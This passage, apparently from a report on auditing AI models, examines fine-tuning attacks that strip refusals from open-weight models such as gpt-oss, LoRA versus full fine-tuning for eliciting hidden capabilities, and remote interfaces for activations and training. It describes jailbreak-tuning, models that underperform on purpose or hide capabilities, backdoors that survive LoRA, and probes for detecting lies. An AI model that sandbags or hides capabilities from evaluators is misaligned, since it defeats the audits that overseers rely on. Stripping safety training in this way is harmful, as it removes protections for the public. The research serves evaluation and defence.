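Developers have not always run such tests before publishing weights. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't report any tampering attacks. OpenAI ran such attacks before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

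OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, data on the dangerous subject and millions of dollars for computing, who still couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker using the company's own reinforcement learning tools. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. The rest aimed to improve its skills in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it could use a browser and a command line.

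OpenAI wanted to know whether the result reached "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help they couldn't otherwise get in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, using a helpful-only version of o3 for biology. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much its release would add to what people could already download.

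Fine-tuning made a large difference on some biology tests. On long written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline. It still scored below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On these, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

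The training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model improved slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. It scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. On five simulated computer networks, every model tested scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions, but neither method added more than four points.

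They attribute this to the kind of mistakes the model made. It gave up on promising approaches, wasted time on slow commands and misused its tools. These are weaknesses in carrying out long tasks of any sort, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on such tasks. It never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

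The negative result is formally a lower bound on the worst case, although Wallace and colleagues call their study an estimate of it. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, that the tools they gave the model were simple, and that further training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more capability. The model card likewise describes the capture-the-flag scores as probable lower bounds.

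The evidence is still stronger than that from most failed attacks, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training tools, its knowledge of the model and a budget of that size. It is most informative about attackers who would use the same methods with fewer resources, and less so about those with a new method or the patience to keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that about 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on the professional-level set to 75%. That many attempts would be practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but much less so for someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

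Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. A larger problem is judging a model by how much it adds to existing open models. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art among open models. If every developer reasons this way, a series of releases could reach High capability without any one of them adding much. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

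OpenAI later relied on the same study for gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It argued that the worst-case estimate still applied because the new training added no biology or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for a close descendant, but Che and colleagues restored hazardous knowledge by training on harmless text, so the absence of dangerous data does not prove that nothing has changed.

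### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft, confidential details of the training data and results from a fine-tuned version of another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

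Some of the changes affected the training itself. METR (2025) had recommended fine-tuning on material closer to the protocol test, where o3 had fallen short of experts, and OpenAI added some. So an auditor can influence a fine-tuning experiment without access to the weights, by telling the developer what to train on and examining the results. This adds little security risk for the developer, but the auditor depends on the developer to carry out the training competently and report it fully.

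OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best. OpenAI tried this on some of the tests and expected it to add little. The second was to drop the protocol test from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. The third was to compare refusals between open and closed models differently.

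METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had concluded the fine-tuned model was below High without publishing what scores would have put it above. When METR pressed, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. Withholding the thresholds weakens the study more than any gap in the training does, because an outsider can check that the model scored below o3 on most tests but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

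The review was also narrow. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask what a better-funded group might do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model at great expense and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from the improved version. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8.

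### When more queries can replace deeper access

If a developer refuses access to a model's internals, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) offers a way to work out when the extra queries make up for the missing access.

They describe an audit by three quantities. Access, *ℓ*, runs from the model's final answer through its scores or token probabilities to the activations of more and more layers. Data, *n*, is the number of queries. Compute, *p*, is the size of the probe that the auditor trains to turn the model's responses into a verdict. For each combination they train many probes and record the best performance, *P(ℓ, n, p)*. Combinations with equal performance form a level curve, like a line joining points of equal height on a map. More queries can replace one level of access if there is some larger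 number of queries *n′* for which

*P(ℓ, n′, p)* = *P(ℓ + 1, n, p)*

If no such *n′* exists, the auditor needs the access.

The miniature enzyme model illustrates both cases. An auditor who samples replies needs about 300 queries to estimate EcoRI's 27% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 7,600 to get within one point. At the lower accuracy, one query that returns token probabilities therefore replaces about 300 that don't. But if the interface always returns the most likely reply, the auditor can't estimate the 27% by sampling, however many queries they send.

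Goyal and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers for this experiment. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough of them.

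The second experiment is more relevant to an auditor who works through a developer's interface. A dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a *different* input, chosen to look plausible, and the auditor had to spot the substitution. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 means guessing. With final answers alone, the probe stayed at about 0.5. Seeing the score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped only when the auditor could see some internals, and most of that benefit came from the first hundred or so.

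In the third experiment, the auditor had to tell lies from honest replies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. More queries could therefore make up for most of the missing access on average, and for all of it on the Mistral model.

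These probes were trained to detect one kind of lie, told on instruction. On other kinds, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one type, in which a model gave a different answer under pressure than it otherwise would have, deeper access made the probes slightly worse, probably because they had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor who asks for activations therefore cannot assume that a probe trained on one kind of misbehaviour will detect another.

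None of the three tasks was capability elicitation, and the experiments allowed access to activations at most, not fine-tuning. But the test of whether more queries can replace access also applies to fine-tuning. For the model with representation rerouting, using thousands of forward passes to search for better prompts raised the WMDP score by two points, while at most a few dozen training steps raised it by 40. If more queries could close that gap, it would take far more than Che and colleagues tried.

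The gap that OpenAI found in the biology tests was easier to close, because refusals accounted for much of it. An auditor could probably have learned most of what the fine-tuning showed by prompting a helpful-only version of gpt-oss with a web browser. Without fine-tuning, however, an auditor testing a new model can't easily tell whether refusals are the only thing limiting its performance.

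## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning for eliciting capability

An auditor who gets permission to fine-tune a model will often have to use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added numbers called an adapter. Remote training services, such as Tinker from the AI company Thinking Machines, usually offer LoRA. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, says this makes commercial sense because a service can process many customers' requests together if they are all training adapters for the same frozen model. The developer isn't limited to LoRA, and neither is a thief who has copied the weights. If full fine-tuning brings out abilities that LoRA doesn't, an auditor who relies on such a service will miss them.

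### What an adapter can change

Let *W* be one of the model's weight matrices, with *m* rows and *n* columns. Full fine-tuning may change every number in it. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The rank, *r*, limits how many independent directions the change can have, and the constant *α* scales the change. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

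An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 8,192 × 16 numbers in *B* and the same number in *A*, for a total of 262,144, or 0.39% of the original count. At rank 256, the share is 6.25%.

Restricting the update to low rank loses nothing when the necessary change is simple. In the miniature enzyme model, one training step changed the first weights of the three replies by −1.46, −0.07 and +1.54, and left the second weights unchanged. That change is a column of those three numbers multiplied by the row (1, 0), so a rank-1 adapter could have represented it exactly. In a real model, every token of training text contributes such a product to the change in each matrix, so a long run on varied text can build up a change that no low-rank adapter can reproduce exactly.

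### Where LoRA falls behind

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. In some runs they trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, much as a developer does in original training. In others they used question-and-answer data, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They tried LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and searched for each method's best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They tested the trained models on 164 Python programming problems and 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

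| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions with answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions with answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When trained on raw code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. When trained on raw mathematical text, it never matched full fine-tuning. On questions and answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256, but not always at lower ranks. After four passes through the coding questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

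The coding results also depended on how many attempts the model could make. When Biderman and colleagues sampled up to 256 solutions per problem, full fine-tuning beat rank-256 LoRA only when the model had fewer than 64 attempts. An auditor who can sample many solutions may therefore lose less by using LoRA than one who samples only one.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning over a wide range of conditions. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but the paper agrees with Biderman and colleagues that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. On one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, high-rank adapters learned at about the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept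 up at first but then slowed down, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to adapters reaching their storage capacity. It estimates that a text dataset contains about one bit of information per token, and cites earlier research that found a network can store about two bits per parameter. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter covering all layers has 0.70 billion parameters, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million and could store about 88 million bits. An auditor with 512 worked answers of 500 tokens each has about 256,000 bits of training data, which would fit in an adapter of any rank. A billion tokens of biology papers would exceed the capacity of the rank-16 adapter but fit in the rank-256 one.

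This calculation is only a rough guide, because it estimates the room needed to memorise a dataset, and a general skill may need much less. It also doesn't explain why, in the 2024 study, a rank-64 adapter for Llama 2 7B finished eight points below the best result from full fine-tuning. The adapter has about 160 million parameters, more than enough by this estimate for the 73 million tokens of coding questions. Different measures may account for some of the disagreement between the two studies. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines measured how well the model predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

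### Reinforcement learning needs very little room

Thinking Machines also used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems. Even rank-1 adapters matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the results. Training Qwen3 8B on a larger, harder set gave nearly identical learning curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The reason is that each reward carries very little information. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt provides one bit, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. This argument applies to the usual algorithms, which give one reward at the end of each attempt. Other algorithms might extract more information from each attempt.

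LoRA also needs less arithmetic than full fine-tuning, slightly more than two-thirds as much per pass by Thinking Machines' count. This may not save time in practice, because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to train more slowly in standard software at a fixed batch size.

### Equal scores from different weights

Two models can score the same on the task they trained on and still differ in what else they can do. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences in the weights. They broke each matrix down into its singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, ranked by how strongly it acts on each. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest directions. LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. In formal terms, a singular vector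 *y* of the trained matrix is an intruder if

highest cos(*y*, *xᵢ*) over all *i* < *ε*

where the *xᵢ* are the original matrix's singular vectors, the cosine measures how closely two directions align, and *ε* is a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent from a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths.

Intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting, meaning the loss of abilities outside the training task. In one model trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on maths by only 0.1%.

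LoRA still usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. After training on coding questions, Biderman and colleagues' model averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science with a rank-64 adapter, and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models that performed equally well on the training task. This helps auditors, who often train on one subject and test on another, because a low score on a hacking test may reflect damage that training did to the model's general abilities.

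LoRA loses its advantage over full fine-tuning, and can forget more, if the learning rate is too high or the same model goes through several rounds of training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and its earlier skills deteriorated faster than under full fine-tuning. An auditor running several tests should therefore start each one from the original model with a new adapter.

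Adapters may also leave out some layers entirely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the two methods in reinforcement learning and found that LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning. LoRA did not change the input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, or the output layer, which turns numbers into token scores. The miniature enzyme model's refusal depended on weights in the output layer. An adapter that did not cover that layer would have had to remove the refusal indirectly, by changing the activations that reach it.

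### Unlocking a skill and teaching one

LoRA fell furthest behind full fine-tuning largely in experiments that taught the model something new. Training on billions of tokens of code can give a model knowledge it never had, and storing that knowledge requires capacity. An auditor testing for hidden capabilities is trying to elicit what the model already knows, which seems to require far smaller changes to the weights.

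*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap. A single rank-16 adapter for the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has more parameters than were trained in either case.

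*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with a variant of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights to 91% on grade-school maths. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, less than the text of a typical problem, so they could not have taught the model arithmetic. The choice of model probably helped. Thinking Machines used Llama in its first maths experiments because Qwen's original training had included data that improved its maths, which made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added. That earlier training makes Qwen a good example for an auditor looking for latent skills.

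Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. That would still be only 1,300 to 13,000 parameters, so an ordinary adapter has more than enough parameters for either method if the model already has the skill.

*Bits That Count* (2026) measures the difference between unlocking a skill and teaching one by estimating how many bits of generalisable information a model takes in during training, a quantity called excess description length. Unlocking a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough. These estimates also predicted when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning.

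*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one may look identical until training begins, so an auditor can't tell them apart from the model's answers before fine-tuning. Once training begins, a jump in performance after a single example suggests that it unlocked an existing capability, while slow gains over millions of tokens suggest that it taught a new one.

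### Capabilities that a model is hiding

Those studies dealt mostly with skills that nobody had tried to suppress. Few studies directly compare the methods on suppressed skills, and their results are noisy. Niyigaba and colleagues included both methods among their baselines, with four demonstrations and five runs of each. On models told to underperform, full fine-tuning scored higher in eight of nine comparisons, by less than 7 percentage points each time. LoRA scored higher on three of the four models *trained* to underperform. The variation between runs was often larger than the difference between methods. For one Qwen model on a science test, the standard deviation across the full fine-tuning runs was 32 points. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned each method on separate questions but don't report the adapter's rank or learning rate, so the scores are weak evidence of how well LoRA could have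 done with the best settings.

*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) used fine-tuning to recover private data from small language models. Full fine-tuning recovered slightly more than LoRA from the two smallest versions of GPT-2, by 2 and 6 points. It did worse than LoRA on the two larger models, trailing by 11 points on GPT-2 Large. This was an early side experiment with three runs per method, but it provides no evidence that training more parameters reliably recovers more data.

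The most serious concern about LoRA comes from research on backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data can overwrite a backdoor, while LoRA often leaves it in place. Low rank alone doesn't explain this well, so a larger adapter may not solve the problem.

The comparison with hidden capabilities is imperfect. A password-locked model performs badly by default, so training it on good answers without the password directly targets the poor performance. But a model that underperforms only when it detects a test is more like a backdoored model whose trigger is the test. If an auditor trains it on examples that look nothing like the test, LoRA might improve its answers to those examples without fixing its underperformance on the test. The auditor can address this by writing training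 prompts in the same format as the test but with different problems.

### Settings that can spoil a run

An auditor who copies the learning rate from a full fine-tuning recipe will probably undertrain the LoRA adapter. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The ratio seemed to be closer to 15 in runs of fewer than about 100 steps, which include many elicitation experiments. Biderman and colleagues also found a roughly tenfold difference. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes LoRA as more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning, especially to the learning rate.

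A poor learning rate can change the outcome of a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, 15 times with each method. The first comparison was inconclusive. With learning rates chosen on separate validation data, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equivalent. LoRA's score had risen almost two points, and its results varied a third as much between runs.

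How well LoRA works depends on which layers it adapts, as well as on how many parameters it trains. The original LoRA recipe adapted only the attention matrices, and many later projects copied it. Thinking Machines got worse results that way than by adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. The gap remained when both adapters had about 250 million parameters. Biderman and colleagues agree. A service that adapts only attention layers therefore gives an auditor a weaker tool, and raising the rank doesn't make up for it.

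Published advice on the scaling constant *α* conflicts. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks worked well only with *α* set to twice the rank. Thinking Machines kept *α* at 32 for every rank and could not improve on that. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that fixing *α* at 8 gave equal scores on the training task but much more forgetting. Since *α* and the learning rate both affect the size of the updates, an auditor can reasonably fix *α* and search over the learning rate, while checking that the model keeps its general abilities.

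LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning when the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, is large. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap widened as batches grew, regardless of LoRA's rank. The gap was small at a batch size of 32, and both methods did best with small batches anyway.

Good settings cannot make up for poorly chosen training examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* to measure how far each attack could undo the models' refusals. LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data were separate attacks, but the most severe was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains on harmful examples combined with tricks for getting round refusals. The benchmark measures compliance, so it can't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning recovers more skill. Its procedure is still a good one for auditors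 to follow. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for every pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models appeared very harmful after training but had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful.

### When a LoRA run finds nothing

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model on the particular task as two common ways to elicit a dangerous capability. It counts training any part of the model as fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. If a run fails to elicit the capability, whether that is evidence about the model depends on whether the training worked.

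The auditor can check this in stages. If the error on the training examples did not fall, the run failed and gives no evidence about the model. If the error fell on those examples but not on similar ones kept out of training, the model may have memorised the answers. If it fell on both, the auditor still needs to check that the same recipe can uncover a suppressed skill in this model. To test this, the developer can host a version of the model that shows a harmless skill only when given a password, and the auditor can try to recover the skill without the password. Failure would suggest a problem with the recipe, while success would make it more likely that the recipe can recover other hidden skills, though real ones may be harder to unlock.

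Suppose the checks succeed, the adapter covers all layers, the auditor has searched over learning rates, and the score on the dangerous task still doesn't change. The auditor can then say that the model probably has no capability that examples of this kind would easily unlock. For small sets of good demonstrations, I expect full fine-tuning to add little.

The available comparisons give no strong reason to think otherwise, but few of them involved hidden capabilities, and none of those few tested a leading commercial model.

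A failed LoRA run supports a narrower conclusion if the auditor used reinforcement learning and the model never produced a successful attempt. Full fine-tuning would have failed too, because there were no successes to reinforce. The auditor needs demonstrations or easier versions of the task before a failure is good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

A failed LoRA run is also weak evidence of what someone could *teach* the model. A thief with the weights could train all of them on billions of tokens of specialist text, the kind of training in which LoRA fell furthest behind full fine-tuning. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the relevant attacker may be a customer who can use only the same LoRA service as the auditor. In that case LoRA is the right test, provided the auditor has at least as much data, computing time and control over the settings as the customer.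 To cover theft or release of the weights, the auditor could ask the developer to repeat the most promising run with full fine-tuning on the same examples and report both scores.

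## Remote interfaces for activations, gradients and training

An auditor can use most white-box methods without a copy of the weights if whoever holds the model will run the auditor's instructions on it. Two kinds of service already do this for open-weight models. One kind lets users read and change activations, and the other lets them train adapters. Customers of closed models have had more limited access, uploading examples and then querying the resulting fine-tuned model.

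### Sending an experiment to the model

NNsight is an open-source Python library for experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs those experiments on models that it hosts. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together through deferred execution. NNsight records the user's operations as a graph instead of running them immediately, and NDIF later runs them as part of the model's computation.

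One common experiment is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out what they contribute. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for patching Llama 3.1 8B with two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". On NDIF, the experiment would go like this:

1. The auditor's computer downloads a skeleton of the model, which gives the name and shape of every layer but contains no weights.
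2. The auditor writes three instructions: take the sixth layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum", write it over the same layer's output at the last token of "Louvre", and save the final token scores. NNsight records them without running anything.
3. NNsight converts the instructions to text and sends them to NDIF with the two prompts.
4. NDIF puts the request in a queue, then runs both prompts through its copy of Llama. At the sixth layer, the server makes the replacement and continues with the altered activations.
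5. The server returns the token scores, the only values the auditor saved. The top-scoring token for the Louvre prompt has changed from "Paris" to "Rome".

The result suggests that, by the sixth layer, the activations at the landmark's name contain the information the model uses to name the city.

In formal terms, the model's computation consists of values *V* and operations *A*, and the experiment adds its own values *V′* and operations *A′*. Two sets of links join them:

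getters ⊆ *V* × *A′*, setters ⊆ *V′* × *A*

A getter passes one of the model's values to the user's operations, and a setter passes one of the user's values back into the model. The combined graph of the model's and user's operations can't contain loops, so an activation from layer 20 can't change layer 5 during the same run. Getters and setters are enough for steering and for Le and colleagues' reference-grafting, which reads a layer's output, changes one coordinate and writes it back.

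NNsight can also return gradients, and a user can bundle many runs into a single request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code for training a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B and a rank-4 LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 70B. In the LoRA example, the host creates the adapter, runs the whole training loop and returns the trained adapter. The example shows that a user can write LoRA training in NNsight, but the training task is trivial (answering "Paris" to a blank prompt) and doesn't show that anyone has used the interface to elicit a hidden capability.

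The user chooses which values to save. This is harmless with an open model, but the developer of a closed model would have to restrict the choice, since activations and scores can help reconstruct the weights. For instance, the developer could let an auditor train a probe on the host and return only its accuracy. Returning summaries is also faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over many people's computers and has users make their changes on their own machines. The two performed about equally when they only ran the model, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals had to send activations to the user and back.

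The developer would also need to check that an auditor's instructions don't hide weights in a permitted result. A reviewer can check one of NNsight's graphs more easily than an arbitrary program, because the graphs draw on a known set of operations, including 217 basic ones from PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. A long sequence of individually harmless operations could still leak the weights, though. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models remotely, runs arbitrary code, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe for several users to share one copy of a model.

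### Speed, sharing and the models on offer

NDIF saves users the time it takes to load a model, but adds a delay to each request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured both, using a batch of 32 examples for patching:

| Model and step | User's own server | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, loading | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching | 0.3 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B, loading | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
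| Llama 3.1 70B, patching | 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

They write that remote execution is faster for models with 3 billion weights or more. This is true only if the time to load the model is included, because patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size they tested. From these figures, a user with a suitable server would spend less total time than on NDIF after about 8 separate requests on the smaller model and 114 on the larger. Bundling requests reduces the delay. For most users, the greater benefit of NDIF is that they don't need their own server, since a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

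Users share one loaded copy of each model. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the service with up to 100 simulated users, it processed requests one after another, and the typical waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. An audit with a deadline would probably need its own reserved copy of the model.

By 2026, NDIF offered free access to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion weights and DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion, running on seven servers with 32 GPUs in total. Users could also ask the service to load other open models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as an example.

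NDIF hosts no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer this kind of access while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. The server software is free, so a developer could install it on its own machines. Garçon dates from 2021, so at least one leading developer has long been able to give its own researchers remote access to internals. Extending that access to outsiders would mainly require permission and tighter control over outputs, rather than new technology.

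### Training one step at a time

Thinking Machines' Tinker divides training between the user's computer and the company's servers. The user handles the data, the training loop and the tests with a script that can run on an ordinary processor. The servers do the heavy computation on open models such as Llama and Qwen. The user controls the servers mainly through three commands.

The first command, *forward_backward*, sends training examples as tokens and marks the tokens the model should learn to produce. The host runs the model, calculates the error and its gradients, and returns the total error and the log-probability of each target token, but keeps the gradients. If the miniature enzyme model were on such a service, an auditor training it on the GGATCC question would learn that BamHI had a log-probability of −0.72, but not that the gradient for the first "Sorry" weight was 1.46. The second,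 *optim_step*, sends settings such as the learning rate and tells the host to update the adapter. The third, *sample*, sends a prompt and returns the model's reply.

The user can also define the error, or loss, without showing the formula to the host. As Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains, the method relies on the chain rule:

effect of a parameter on the loss = sum over tokens of (effect of the token's log-probability on the loss) × (effect of the parameter on that log-probability)

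The host runs the model once and returns the log-probabilities. The user's computer calculates the first factor for each token and sends it back, and the host runs the model again to calculate the second. If the loss is the square of the log-probability and BamHI has a log-probability of −0.72, the first factor is 2 × −0.72 = −1.44. The host needs only that number from the user to compute the correct gradient. A custom loss takes 1.5 times as much arithmetic as a built-in one and up to three times as long.

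Tinker doesn't provide white-box access in the sense used by Charnock and colleagues, which includes access to activations and gradients as well as fine-tuning. Its custom losses can depend only on log-probabilities, so an auditor can't, for example, train a model to keep a probe's reading constant.

Reinforcement learning uses the same commands. The auditor samples several attempts at a problem, grades them locally and gives each an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others. If two of eight attempts succeed and success scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The host then minimises

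loss = −sum over tokens of (*p*/*q*) × advantage

where *p* is the token's current probability and *q* its probability when the model produced it. A second built-in version removes the incentive to push *p*/*q* beyond a range of 0.8 to 1.2, which prevents abrupt changes. Users can't adjust that range, but they can grade attempts however they like. retrain, a third-party tool for reinforcement learning on Tinker, keeps the grading and the dataset on the user's computer.

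Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes a training interface similar to Tinker's that also accepts custom losses written in Python, though these require an extra run of the model.

### Fine-tuning closed models in late 2026

Commercial fine-tuning of closed models gives the customer much less control. On OpenAI's service, the customer uploads a file of examples and chooses from a short list of training methods. OpenAI screens the file, trains the model and lets the customer query the result. The customer can follow the training error but can't supply a loss function or obtain gradients.

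Screening is a particular problem for audits of dangerous capabilities because it is meant to catch correct answers about weapons. An auditor might avoid this by training on harmless text, as Che and colleagues did with Llama, but it is uncertain whether that would work on a much larger closed model.

Even this limited route is closing. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs on its self-serve platform from organisations new to fine-tuning. On 2 July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with any models fine-tuned from them, so a customer who fine-tuned one of them on the last permitted day would have about a week to test it.

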